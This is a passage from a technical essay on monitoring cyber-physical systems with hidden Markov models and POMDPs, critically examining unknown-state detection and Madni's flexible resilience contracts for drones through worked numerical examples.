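where $\xi_t(i,j)$ is the probability, given the whole record, that the system was in state $i$ at step $t$ and in state $j$ at the next step, and $\gamma_t(i)$ is the probability that it was in $i$ at step $t$. Emission probabilities get the same treatment. The algorithm then repeats the calculation with the new estimates until they stop changing.

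Schaffeld, Bernemann and colleagues point out in *Lifecycle-Based View on Cyber-Physical System Models Using Extended Hidden Markov Models* that the algorithm finds only a local optimum, so the result depends on where it starts. They also doubt that the model alone can show why it increasingly mismatches the data, since the cause may be the model, the sensors or the machine itself. Their method can narrow down where the error is, but they leave a domain expert to decide which of the three is at fault.

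### Inference by elimination

Madni's chapter offers an intuition for how a monitor could recognise a state that nobody has described. It uses a general diagram with four known states and reasons that if the system is not in S1, S2, S3 or S4, it must be in one of the hidden states. That is valid if the hidden states cover everything else. But the monitor observes only readings, and it can use a reading to rule out S1 only if S1 can never produce that reading.

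Inferring an unknown condition by elimination can easily go wrong, as in an example from Schaffeld and colleagues. A bedroom and a kitchen connect only through a corridor, and each of the three has an occupancy sensor. The bedroom sensor triggers, followed by the kitchen sensor, but the corridor sensor doesn't. A model without sensor errors gives this sequence a probability of zero, so elimination would suggest an unknown condition, such as a second door. If the model allows for missed and false readings, the most probable explanation is that someone walked through the corridor and its sensor missed them.

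The two-computer system allows a more exact test. Suppose the comparator occasionally returns a garbled code, called an "odd" reading. At each step, the system moves from S1 to H1 with probability 0.001. An odd reading has a probability of 0.0001 in S1 and 0.1 in H1. To keep the arithmetic short, S1 and H1 are the only states, and the system is known to start in S1.

After one step the predicted probabilities are 0.999 for S1 and 0.001 for H1. Then an odd reading arrives:

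$$b(H1) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.1}{0.001 \times 0.1 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.50.$$

The reading is a thousand times as likely in H1 as in S1, but H1 was about a thousand times less likely than S1 before the reading, so the two states are now about equally likely. Elimination would have put the belief in H1 at 1.

Now suppose H1 lasts to the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns to S1. The predicted probability of H1 is then about 0.45. A second odd reading raises it to about 0.999, so the right response to the first was to wait for another.

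These results depend heavily on how often the normal state produces odd readings:

| Probability of an odd reading in S1 | Belief in H1 after one | Belief in H1 after two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The first row is elimination. To get close to it, engineers need to know the rare outputs of the normal state, S1, very well. They would have to observe S1 for about 30,000 steps without an odd reading to be 95 per cent confident that the probability of such a reading is below 0.0001. This is at least feasible, because normal operation is the only condition with plentiful data.

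The calculation also assumes that, given the state, each reading is independent of the last, but glitches often are not independent. If an odd reading in S1 had a 50% chance of repeating at the next step, a second odd reading would lower the belief in H1 from 0.50 to about 0.15.

### What does an unlisted condition look like?

H1 needs emission probabilities before anyone has seen the condition it represents, and the 0.1 in the example has no justification. Smyth and Mellstrom faced this problem at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory two decades before flexible contracts appeared. In *Failure Monitoring in Dynamic Systems* (1993), they wanted to detect faults in the motors that point large radio antennas. They could cause faults deliberately on a 34-metre test antenna, but not on the 70-metre antennas in regular use, so they needed a method that could work without fault data.

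They summarised the motor current by its standard deviation and two numbers that relate each value to the previous ones. For the normal state, they fitted a distribution to data. For an "unknown fault" state, they worked out the range that each number could take and spread the probability evenly over it. For example, the standard deviation is about 20 millivolts in normal operation, and they judged that no fault would push it above 1 volt, so under an unknown fault every value between 0 and 1 volt was equally likely. Normal readings cluster in a small part of the range, so a reading there is far more probable under the normal state, while a reading elsewhere is more probable under an unknown fault. The method therefore identifies unknown faults by elimination, but allows for the normal state occasionally producing unusual readings.

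Smyth and Mellstrom trained the model on normal data and one known fault, then tested it on data from a different day that included three faults it had not been trained on, one of them a real, intermittent encoder failure. The model assigned all three to the unknown state. It also raised at least two short alarms during a period they had recorded as normal. After rechecking the sensor data, they concluded that the antenna had probably been in a transient state nobody had noticed.

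They concede that the choice of range is partly arbitrary and that it sets the balance between missed faults and false alarms. Allowing a standard deviation of up to 2 volts would have halved the density, so each of these readings would have counted half as much towards an unknown fault.

Another option is to build the catch-all from the normal state. Quinn and Williams (2007) did this in *Known Unknowns* for premature babies in intensive care. Their "X-factor" copies the model of normal behaviour and doubles the variance of its random disturbances. For a single reading with a bell-shaped distribution, values more than about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean are then more likely under the X-factor than under the normal model. A value four standard deviations away is 39 times as likely.

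They had 24-hour records from 13 babies and tested on nine. Clinicians had marked four familiar patterns, such as a slowing heart or the disturbance from taking a blood sample, and the significant episodes that fitted none of them. The X-factor detected those unexplained episodes with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding it hardly changed how well the model detected the familiar patterns, and the score for a slowing heart went from 0.96 to 0.97. In one record, a model with only normality and the X-factor assigned both a blood sample and a real physiological disturbance to the X-factor. Once the model included the familiar patterns, it classified the blood sample correctly and left only the disturbance unexplained. So a catch-all state becomes more informative as engineers add more of the ordinary explanations to the model.

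Each method still relies on an assumption about the unknown. In the single-reading version, the X-factor is based on the assumption that strange conditions vary more than normal ones. A sensor stuck at a typical heart rate varies less, so each of its readings would be slight evidence that conditions are normal. Smyth and Mellstrom's model would probably detect a stuck sensor, because the standard deviation is one of its observations and a value near zero would be unusual.

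### Starting from zero

Madni's chapter initially sets the transition rates to and from H1 to zero and updates them as the system runs. *Constructing Models for Systems Resilience* instead starts hidden states with "very low, but non-zero" transition and emission probabilities. The difference matters because the standard methods cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

If the belief in H1 and every rate into H1 are zero, the belief update predicts a probability of zero for H1. Multiplying that by an emission probability leaves it at zero, however strange the reading is. But in the worked example, with an entry probability of one in a million, the belief in H1 passes 0.99 at the third odd reading.

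Baum-Welch has the same limitation. The fractional count for a move from S1 to H1 is proportional to the current estimate of that transition probability. If the estimate is zero, the count is zero, and the next estimate stays zero. Some Bayesian methods for learning transition probabilities add a small imaginary count to each transition before any data arrive, which amounts to starting with a non-zero estimate.

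The estimated probability of moving from S1 to H1 can start at zero and still rise if visits to H1 are counted by elimination. A rule outside the model records a visit to H1 whenever no listed state explains a reading. One such visit in 10,000 steps from S1 raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0001. This is presumably the method meant in the chapter.

However, the rule can also confirm a state that does not exist. Suppose there is no H1, and S1 itself gives an odd reading once in 10,000 steps. Over 100,000 steps, the rule records about ten visits to H1. The resulting estimates are that S1 leads to H1 with probability 0.0001, that H1 always gives odd readings, and that S1 never does, because all ten were counted as visits to H1. At the next odd reading, the belief in H1 is exactly 1. Madni's chapter acknowledges that the hidden states it postulates may not exist, but this way of counting would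 never reveal that.

A low non-zero start avoids the trap, but engineers still have to choose the starting values. A state's emission probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot all be very low. With four possible readings, at least one must have a probability of 0.25 or more. Their effect on the belief in a hidden state depends on how they compare with those of the known states. If H1 gave odd readings the same probability as S1, 0.0001, an odd reading would be no evidence for H1, and the belief in H1 would stay at 0.001. Engineers who add several hidden states also need to give them different starting values, because Baum-Welch assigns identical states identical counts on every pass, so they would remain identical.

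### Hard cases

The first is the shared software bug, where the comparator reads "agree". If the bug produces every reading with the same probability as S1 does, no reading favours H1 over S1. In the worked example, the belief in H1 would settle at about 1 per cent, the share of time the system spends there under the model, whether or not the bug was present. Smyth and Mellstrom acknowledge that a monitor can detect an unknown state only as far as the observations carry information about it. Engineers can add observations without anticipating the particular bug, for instance by devising a test input with a known answer and regularly sending it to both computers.

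Training during operation can make a gradual fault look normal. If a sensor degrades slowly, each retraining makes its latest errors a little more probable under S1. Readings that would have been unusual in the first month may be ordinary by the twelfth, without any ever being assigned to H1.

Two different conditions can also produce the same readings. Suppose radiation sometimes flips a bit in memory, an error that soon corrects itself, and a connector sometimes works loose, which always ends in failure. Out of 100 visits to H1, 90 are bit flips and 10 are loose connectors. The model learns that a visit to H1 leads to failure 10 per cent of the time, but the true figure for any one visit is either 0 or 100 per cent. If maintenance staff happen to inspect a bit flip and report that H1 is good, the next loose connector will be treated as good too.

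The two conditions can still be told apart despite their identical readings if they last for different lengths of time. If a bit flip continues to the next step with probability 0.5 and a loose connector with probability 0.95, then a condition that is still present after ten steps is almost 99 per cent likely to be a loose connector. A model needs a second hidden state besides H1 to use this difference, because the next state in a Markov chain depends on the present state and not on how long the system has been in it. Smyth and Mellstrom suggested something similar, dividing the unknown state into intermittent, transient and permanent faults. If two conditions match in both timing and readings, no amount of data will separate them, and someone has to inspect the equipment.

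The hardest case is a condition that destroys the system the first time it occurs, because the system can't then learn from counting occurrences. If a drone has flown 100,000 steps without meeting the condition, we can be 95 per cent confident that the condition's probability is below about 3 in 100,000 per step, but that still allows 30 occurrences in a million steps. The rule for H1, to wait and see, is also wrong here. When the condition occurs, the system can use only the risk that designers assigned to H1 beforehand.

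Operators can use data from a lost drone to improve the model for the rest of the fleet, if the data survive. Suppose drones enter H1 on 100 occasions, and on 20 of them the drone is lost before it transmits anything. The record contains only the 80 harmless visits, so the learned probability of loss is zero when the true one is 20 per cent. Operators can correct this by adding the lost drones to the counts by hand, if they can tell what state the drones were in.

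### Letting the list of states grow

A single H1 is too crude when it covers several conditions. A POMDP doesn't divide it automatically, because a POMDP's probabilities don't cover uncertainty about the model itself, as AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) explains. *Constructing Models for Systems Resilience* describes adding a state when an observation fits none of the existing ones, and adding more if later observations require them after the model has used up its first hidden states.

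Taken literally, the first rule would seldom apply to a model with a broad catch-all state, because that state is designed to fit any observation. The test has to be whether the listed states explain the observation. The paper's drone example blurs the distinction between foreseen and unforeseen conditions. Its battery model has three visible states and a number of hidden ones, the first of which reports "Battery Degraded" and the last "Unknown". A degraded battery is a foreseen condition that the sensors cannot detect directly, so only the last state represents the unforeseen.

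A monitor can flag an unfamiliar condition after two readings, but adding a new state to the model takes more evidence. Going from four states to five, with four possible readings, adds eight free transition probabilities and three free emission probabilities. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule of thumb, these 11 parameters are justified after 10,000 steps only if they improve the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the record, by about 51. An odd reading that the new state makes a thousand times more likely contributes at most 6.9, so justifying the state takes at least eight such readings.

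*Expandable-Partially Observable Markov Decision-Process Framework for Modeling and Analysis* (Pouya and Madni, 2021) applies an expandable POMDP to autonomous vehicles. The model starts with an ordinary list of states and an empty set of hidden ones. When no existing state explains a reading, the model adds a hidden state and enlarges its tables of transitions, emissions and rewards. Known states get a small probability, such as 0.01, of leading to the new one. A heuristic sets the probabilities of transitions out of the new state. One version gives the highest probability to the usual result of each action, so that speeding up probably leads to the state "faster". Another chooses the probabilities that make the safest action rank highest.

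This assumes that a new condition produces a new kind of reading, which the shared software bug does not. The first heuristic also assumes that actions have their usual effects in a condition nobody has seen before, but unexpected ice is dangerous precisely because braking does not have its usual effect. The figure of 0.01 is also a problem if training doesn't reduce it quickly. After ten hidden states have been added, a normal state would lead to one of them on one step in ten.

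An infinite hidden Markov model replaces the heuristics with a probability distribution over models with any number of states. In a simplified version, suppose the system has made $n$ moves from S1, $n_j$ of them to state $j$ (staying in S1 counts as a move to S1). The next move leads to $j$ with probability $n_j/(n+\alpha)$, and to a state never visited before with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a number chosen in advance. With $\alpha = 1$, the chance of a new state is 0.001 after 999 moves and 0.0001 after 9,999. This chance never reaches zero, so the model avoids the zero-probability problem.

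It assumes that surprises become rarer as the record gets longer. That is reasonable for a machine in a stable environment, but wrong for one that is wearing out or has just been moved to a different climate. Someone must also choose beforehand the distribution from which new states draw their emission probabilities, and whoever does so still has to answer a version of Smyth and Mellstrom's question about what an unknown fault looks like.

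*The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* extends this approach to systems that choose actions, because domain knowledge often cannot supply a POMDP's structure or parameters. *Unknown Signal Detection in Switching Linear Dynamical System Noise* (2023) uses a related method more cautiously, to monitor radio traffic. Its model learns the ordinary background of interference and noise, including how many patterns it contains, and the detector looks for signals that deviate from that background. This is useful for runtime assurance because engineers can examine the learned background before they rely on it.

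Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, start with a decision-maker who knows that there are states and actions she is unaware of. They conclude that the unknown states cause no major problem. This seems to contradict the discussion above, but their model has no hidden states. The decision-maker sees that a state is new as soon as she arrives in it and can then study it with standard methods, so their model leaves out the difficulty of recognising H1.

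Halpern and colleagues concentrate on unknown actions, which matter for H1 too, since recognising a strange condition is of little use if nobody has thought of the action that would end it. Their decision-maker has an "explore" action, which may reveal a new action. The chance that it does depends on how many are left to find and how often she has tried without success. If one action is missing and the chance of finding it on try $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, there is an even chance that she never finds it, however long she searches. If the chance is $1/(t+1)$, she is certain to find it eventually, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that she still hasn't after 99 tries. They show that the discovery probability determines whether she can learn to act almost optimally, and whether that takes a reasonable or an exponential amount of time. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) extends the method to continuous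 problems such as flying a robotic helicopter, where very few of the possible actions are useful.

RMAX, the learning algorithm that Halpern and colleagues adapt, is a poor fit for a safety system. It assigns the maximum reward to every action it has not yet tried often enough, which steers the system towards whatever is unfamiliar. The required number of tries is a worst-case figure and can be very large. With four states, a horizon of ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the formula gives about four billion tries of each action in each state.

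The guarantee of near-optimal behaviour is also meaningless if one of the states is a destroyed system. Halpern and colleagues judge a policy by its long-run average reward from the worst starting state, with rewards scaled so that none is negative. If a destroyed system earns nothing from then on, every policy scores zero, so even a policy that destroys the system immediately counts as optimal.

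## Flexible contracts, which use beliefs for assumptions and rewards for guarantees

A belief gives the probability of each state but does not determine which action to take. An invariant contract can't determine the action from a belief either, because its assumption must be true or false, while a belief can be a probability such as 0.6. Flexible contracts, as formulated by 2018, therefore replace the assumption with a belief and the guarantee with a policy that maximises reward, both of which come from a POMDP.

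### POMDPs and policies

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by six things:

- a set of states $S$
- a set of actions $A$
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which depend on the action taken
- a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$
- a set of observations $\Omega$
- emission probabilities $O(o \mid s',a)$, which also depend on the action.

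The belief update is the same as in the two-computer example, except that both sets of probabilities now also depend on the action. An action can therefore change the system's belief as well as its state. For example, turning a drone's camera doesn't move the drone, but it may reveal whether there is an obstacle.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The best policy achieves the highest expected total reward, which satisfies

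$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b_{a,o}) \Big].$$

The first sum is the reward the system expects immediately. The second is the value of the belief it will have next, $b_{a,o}$, averaged over the observations it might get. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. The second sum can make waiting worthwhile, since one more reading may change which action is best.

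*Constructing Models for Systems Resilience* prints a different recursion for the value of a policy $\pi$:

$$U_k^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, U_{k-1}^\pi(s').$$

This gives the value of a state, so it suits a system that always knows which state it is in. A drone using a policy computed this way would first have to reduce its belief to a single state, and much of what follows depends on how it does so. In their 2018 technical report on drones, Madni and colleagues start from the belief version but shorten the calculation. Their procedure looks one step ahead and keeps only the most probable observation for each action, so it leaves out cases where an unlikely reading would have changed the plan.

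### What replaces what

Slides by Madni (2019) summarise the change as replacing "assert-guarantee" with "belief-reward". Madni's chapter in Wade and colleagues relates this to a sense-plan-act cycle, in which sensing corresponds to the assumption and acting to the guarantee.

| | Invariant contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An assumption, true or false | A belief over states |
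| Response | A guarantee that must hold | The action with the highest expected reward |
| Violation | The assumption holds and the guarantee fails | Not defined |
| Change during operation | None | Probabilities, states and actions can all change |

*Resilience Modeling*, in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, presents flexible contracts as an upgrade to contract-based design. That seems fair for the assumption, where "visibility is at least 50 metres" becomes the more informative "visibility is at least 50 metres with probability 0.97".

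Rewards replace guarantees less well than beliefs replace assumptions. A guarantee separates acceptable behaviours from unacceptable ones, whereas a reward only ranks them, and the highest-ranked action may still be terrible. Suppose every action open to a drone will probably destroy it. An invariant contract that requires the drone to survive will probably be violated, and a monitor can report the violation. A policy, however, meets its definition by picking the least bad action. This is useful because the drone has to do something, but it doesn't tell an engineer whether the design is acceptable.

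*Constructing Models for Systems Resilience* defines what it means for an implementation to satisfy an invariant contract, but gives no matching definition for a resilience contract. Without one, engineers can't apply refinement and composition, the operations that let them discover that a sensor and a brake were incompatible before buying either. A designer could restore a pass-or-fail test by adding a probabilistic contract, such as "the drone lands before its battery runs out with probability at least 0.99".

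*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) instead keeps the guarantee and computes a set of assumptions under which it holds. This set may be smaller than necessary, so the method can reject conditions in which the system would still meet the guarantee.

### Contracts for a drone

*Constructing Models for Systems Resilience* gives the fullest published example, a drone that photographs a target. The drone's battery is green at or above a voltage $V_1$, red below a lower voltage $V_2$, and yellow in between. The drone is "healthy" if every subsystem works, "degraded" if at least one performs below specification, and "failed" if at least one doesn't function.

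| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Not over target, healthy, battery green | Go to target |
| Degraded with battery not red, or battery yellow | Return to base |
| Battery red, or failed | Land |
| Unknown health, or unknown battery | Return to base |
| Over target, target centred, healthy | Take images and hover |
| Over target, target to the north-west, healthy | Take images and move south-east |

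Three more rules treat the other diagonal directions in the same way. Each condition is a judgement about the most probable state, although it looks like an ordinary assumption. For example, "healthy" means that the drone's most probable health state is healthy.

The rule for unknown health is much like the earlier rule that a system falls back whenever the monitor can't confirm its assumption. But the rule for unknown health takes effect only when "unknown" is more probable than every alternative, so a drone can keep flying even when its health is far from confirmed.

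Some of the rules conflict. If the drone's health is unknown and its battery is red, one rule sends it to base and another requires it to land. Flying home on a nearly empty battery is presumably the worse choice. A healthy drone centred over its target with a red battery must both hover and land. The paper calls its list partial and doesn't rank the rules. The slides *Combining Formal and Probabilistic Modeling in Resilient Systems Design* (Madni and Sievers, 2019) mention priorities as a way to resolve conflicts, and giving "land" the highest priority would settle both conflicts here.

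A separate problem is that the direction rules send the drone away from the target. The move is meant to centre the target, but the paper defines "north-west" as the target lying north-west of the point directly beneath the drone, and the rule then moves the drone south-east. A more accurate belief would not fix this, because even a drone that was certain of the target's position would fly away from it. The rules work if "north-west" describes the drone's position relative to the target, which is probably what was meant.

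### Turning a belief into a condition

Suppose the drone's belief about its health assigns probability 0.40 to healthy, 0.35 to failed and 0.25 to unknown. Healthy is the most probable state, so with a green battery the drone sets off for the target, even though the probability that something is wrong is 0.60.

This result depends on how finely the designers divided up the faults. If they had used a single "not healthy" state, it would have had a probability of 0.60 and the drone would have turned back. If the model instead added hidden states during operation, and the 0.60 were spread evenly over ten of them, each would have a probability of 0.06 and "healthy" would be the most probable state by a wide margin. Under the most-probable-state rule, the drone can therefore become less likely to respond to faults as the model learns to distinguish more kinds of them.

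The problem gets worse when a rule combines conditions. The rule for going to the target depends on three judgements, that the drone isn't over the target yet, that it is healthy and that its battery is green. If each has a probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the drone still goes even though all three are true only 22 per cent of the time.

The other published rule uses a threshold. Madni's chapter and the technical report by Madni and colleagues both describe a control flow in which a drone moves from "normal motors" to "failed motor" once the belief in failure reaches 0.95. At any lower belief, whether 0.94 or zero, the drone stays in "normal motors".

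Every threshold has a jump somewhere, so the jump alone isn't much of an objection. The value matters more. Let $p$ be the probability that a motor has failed, $M$ the cost of flying on with a failed motor, and $N$ the cost of landing for nothing. Landing is better when $pM > (1-p)N$, which means

$$p > \frac{N}{M+N}.$$

A threshold of 0.95 is therefore correct if landing unnecessarily is 19 times as bad as flying on with a failed motor. For most drones, flying on is surely worse. If it were 20 times as bad as landing unnecessarily, the drone should land once its belief that a motor has failed reaches about 0.05.

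The choice also affects how long the drone takes to respond. Suppose the belief in failure starts at 0.01, and each vibration warning is four times as likely from a failed motor as from a working one. If the motor's state doesn't change between readings, the belief passes the 0.05 threshold at the second warning. Failure becomes the most probable state at the fourth, and the belief passes 0.95 only at the sixth.

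A high threshold could still make sense if "failed motor" triggered something irreversible, such as switching the motor off for good. The drone would then need a second, lower threshold for precautions like slowing down or turning back.

### What the rewards add

A full POMDP policy needs neither rule, because it evaluates each action against the whole belief. Kaelbling and colleagues note that acting on the most probable state may be reasonable in some cases but is not enough in general. For example, a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess.

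Madni and colleagues give their drone a reward of 10 for the right action in a state, a penalty of 20 for a wrong one and a penalty of 1 for waiting. If an action is right with probability $p$, its expected immediate reward is $10p - 20(1-p)$. This is higher than the $-1$ for waiting only if $p$ exceeds 19/30, or about 0.63. With the belief of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a different right action for each state, no action reaches that probability, so the drone waits for another reading.

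Choosing actions by expected reward also works when belief is split between faults, provided that the faults call for the same action. In the report's model, landing is right for both a red battery and a health issue. If the belief is 0.34 in "good to go", 0.33 in a red battery and 0.33 in a health issue, landing is right with probability 0.66. Its expected reward is −0.2, compared with −1 for waiting and −9.8 for carrying on. The policy therefore lands the drone, whereas the most-probable-state rule would continue the mission.

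In the report's simulated example, the drone starts with a belief of 0.25 in each of four states and waits. It later lands when its belief in a health issue reaches 0.68. The report's 0.95 threshold applies only to motors. If the designers had used it for health in general, this drone would have kept flying.

The reward values are the weak point. Every wrong action carries a penalty of 20, so landing a healthy drone gets the same penalty as flying a mission on an empty battery. Slides by Madni (2018) list a measurable reward function and a better method of assigning reward values as future work.

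D'Ambrosio, Adiththan and colleagues at General Motors and the University of Southern California made some progress on this in *An MBSE Approach for Development of Resilient Automated Automotive Systems* (2019). They scored how well a car kept to the centre of its lane, using its progress along the road, its distance from the centre line and its angle. With three steering options, the simulated car swung back and forth many times before settling, and with 19 it did better. The best choice also depended on speed. A car three metres left of the centre line should turn 15 degrees to the right at 10 metres per second, but 10 degrees at 20 metres per second.

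They had not yet combined this score with a POMDP. Lane keeping is also unusually easy to score, because distance from a line is measurable. A flexible contract requires deciding questions such as how many metres off the centre line are as bad as an undetected motor failure, which no simulation can answer.

### A threat to the left or right

Madni's chapter works through a small example in which rewards choose the action. A threat may be to the left of a drone, with probability $L$, or to the right, with probability $R$. The remaining probability, $U = 1 - L - R$, is for "can't decide". The penalty for turning left is

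$$10L - 100R - U,$$

and the penalty for turning right is the same with $L$ and $R$ exchanged. A negative penalty is a reward.

With $L = 0.95$, $R = 0.01$ and $U = 0.04$, the penalty is 9.5 − 1 − 0.04 = 8.46 for turning left and 0.1 − 95 − 0.04 = −94.94 for turning right. The chapter gives 8.49 and −95.94, but these errors don't affect the choice, which is to turn right.

Subtracting one penalty from the other shows what determines the choice:

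$$(10L - 100R - U) - (10R - 100L - U) = 110(L - R).$$

$U$ cancels, so the "can't decide" probability never affects which way the drone turns. The drone turns away from whichever side is more likely to hold the threat, however small the difference. With $L = 0.02$, $R = 0.01$ and $U = 0.97$, it turns right even though it has almost no information about where the threat is.

To remedy this, the drone could hold its course and keep looking, which the chapter mentions as a third action without assigning it a penalty. If the penalty were zero, holding would never be the best action. When $L$ is at least as large as $R$, the better turn is to the right, and its penalty simplifies to $11R - 99L - 1$, which is never above −1. Even with a reward of 2, holding would be best only when the threat has a probability of about 1 per cent or less on each side.

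These rewards favor guessing. At $L = R = 0.5$, either turn has an expected reward of 45, because turning away from the threat earns 100 and turning into it loses only 10. The tiger problem that Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain POMDPs has the same three numbers in different roles. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door has a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door −100 and listening −1. At even odds, opening a door has an expected reward of −45, so listening is better. If only one decision remains, listening is best whenever the probability that the tiger is on the left is between 0.10 and 0.90.

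If the drone uses the tiger problem's numbers and the threat is definitely on one side, it holds its course while the probability of $L$ is between 0.10 and 0.90, and turns otherwise. The "can't decide" probability describes the observer rather than a possible location of the threat, so how to handle it depends on what it means. If it means that the evidence favours neither side, it should be split equally between $L$ and $R$. The almost ignorant drone then has probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, so it holds its course. In the original example, the probabilities become 0.97 and 0.03, and the drone turns right. If "can't decide" instead means that there may be no threat, it should be a separate state, with its own penalty for turning needlessly.

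Planning further ahead can favour holding even more. In the tiger problem with many decisions to come, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two readings if listening is right 85 per cent of the time, or by five if it is right only 65 per cent of the time. In the second case, a lead of four already brings the belief to 0.92, above the one-decision threshold of 0.90, but another reading is still worth the penalty for listening.

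Unlike the tiger, which stays behind its door, the threat may get closer while a drone holds its course. The drone's designers would have to increase the penalty for holding course at every step, or allow it only while the drone can still turn away in time. The second option uses the recoverable set from runtime assurance and needs no rewards.

### When a contract and the policy disagree

If we add an obstacle ahead of the drone in the threat example, the invariant contract from Madni's chapter requires a left turn, but the penalties favour a right turn by 103.4.

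The proponents' descriptions support two readings of how strictly contracts bind the policy. Sievers and Madni originally described invariant assertions as fixed constraints on the system, and Madni and Sievers require that the planner's commands respect physical and regulatory constraints. On this reading, contracts are hard limits, and the policy chooses only among the actions they permit. But in Madni's chapter, contracts initialise the POMDP, and training then updates its probabilities and actions. On that reading, a contract is a starting point that a large enough reward can outweigh.

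If the contract is a hard limit, it allows only one action, so the drone turns left into the threat whatever it believes. If the contract is instead a starting point, it might become an extra penalty $c$ for not turning left. The drone then obeys as long as $110(L-R) < c$. With $c = 50$, it breaks the contract when $L$ exceeds $R$ by more than about 0.45.

| Situation | Hard limit | Starting point with $c = 50$ |
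|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of a threat on the left, $L - R = 0.3$ | Turns left | Turns left |
| Real threat on the left, $L - R = 0.94$ | Turns left, into the threat | Turns right, away from it |
| Faked threat on the left, $L - R = 0.94$, and an undetected wall on the right | Turns left, safely | Turns right, into the wall |

The last case matters because these drones are meant to operate among deceptive opponents. If a contract can be outweighed, anyone who can manipulate the drone's belief can make it break the contract.

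Raising $c$ doesn't reliably help. At 120, no belief about the threat could outweigh the contract in a single step, since the difference can't exceed 110. But rewards accumulate over time. If breaking the contract also gained the drone 14 at every later step, with a discount factor of 0.9, those gains would total 126, which exceeds $c$. If training can adjust the rewards, $c$ may not stay at 120 either.

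Hard limits are the safer design, but this contract is a bad one to make into a hard limit because it prescribes a method. The harm to avoid is hitting the obstacle, and a looser contract forbids only that:

$$\Box(\text{obstacle} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\neg\text{straight}).$$

The policy can now choose between turning left, turning right and hovering, and it turns the drone right based on its belief about the threat. Engineers would need a similar rule for each direction, or the drone could steer into a second obstacle. The general principle would be that contracts rule out harmful actions and the policy uses rewards to choose among the rest.

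Sometimes the contracts will rule out every action, as when a drone has obstacles on all sides and too little power to hover. Its designers could rank the contracts in advance, for example by putting the safety of people on the ground before that of the drone, and let the policy minimise harm within that ranking. Rewards are most useful in situations like this, where no fallback is safe.

A hard limit is also only as firm as its trigger. "Obstacle ahead" is a judgement about hidden states, and if the drone uses the most probable state, an obstacle with a probability of 0.45 doesn't trigger the limit. Triggering it at 0.01 would be much safer and would cause more detours. (Shields, a later way of restricting what a learning system may do, come up with the guarantees for learned models.)

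The drone model by Madni and colleagues gives health precedence over the mission. It has separate POMDPs for the two, and the mission model runs only when the health model enables it. The mission model has no part in the decision to land, so no mission reward can outweigh that decision. This is a simple way to enforce a hard limit, but it does not protect against errors in the health model.

### The claim to be both verifiable and flexible

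How contracts bind the policy also determines how much a proof about them establishes. *Formal Methods in Resilient Systems Design* (Madni, Sievers and colleagues, 2018) claims that its formalism makes model verification easier and is flexible enough to handle nondeterminism. The technical report by Madni and colleagues goes further and claims flexibility "without compromising model verification to an appreciable degree".

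Other statements are weaker. The same report describes trading verification for flexibility and the reverse. Slides by Madni, Sievers and colleagues (2018), in *Extending Formal Modeling for Resilient Systems Design*, call flexibility versus correctness the key trade-off, and Madni's chapter promises formal verification and testing only "to some degree". If the two really trade off, having more of one means having less of the other, and the strong claim is wrong. The argument for it seems to be this:

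1. Engineers can prove statements about invariant contracts.
2. A flexible contract contains invariant contracts.
3. The rest is a POMDP, which engineers can analyse as an ordinary Markov model once it is trained.
4. The POMDP's probabilities, states and policy can change in use.
5. So a flexible contract is both verifiable and flexible.

The first premise is true. So is the second, but proofs about the contracts apply to the system only if the contracts are hard limits. For example, an engineer might prove that a drone that obeys its contracts never flies into an obstacle. That proof no longer covers the drone if its policy may break a contract whenever the reward exceeds 50.

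The third premise applies only once training is finished. With the model and policy fixed, an engineer can calculate, for example, the probability that the system fails from its present state. *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a case study for PRISM, a tool that checks probabilistic models, uses such models to plan a drone's surveillance of a road network. The policy for the tiger problem is also easy to include in an analysis, because it only tracks which side is ahead and by how much. This kind of check would immediately find the fault in the drone's direction rules, since the simulated drone would never centre its target.

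Madni and colleagues add heuristics that use the system's past trajectory when its present state is ambiguous. A Markov analysis would then have to include the relevant history in the state, which can make the model much larger. Their drone also relies on helper functions outside the POMDP to classify sensor readings and carry out decisions, and a proof about the POMDP doesn't cover those functions.

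The argument fails at the fourth premise. The third premise needs the POMDP to be fixed, and a POMDP can't be fixed and changing at the same time.

### Frozen, changing and real

Suppose a drone develops a fault with probability 0.001 at each step of a 500-step mission. It lands as soon as it has a fault, and 2 per cent of these landings destroy it. The probability of losing the drone is

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.999^{500}) \approx 0.0079.$$

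If the requirement is to lose fewer than 1 per cent of drones per mission, the frozen model meets it.

After some flights, training raises the model's fault probability to 0.0015. The probability of loss is then about 0.0106, so the model no longer meets the requirement. The earlier calculation was correct for the previous model, which the drone no longer uses.

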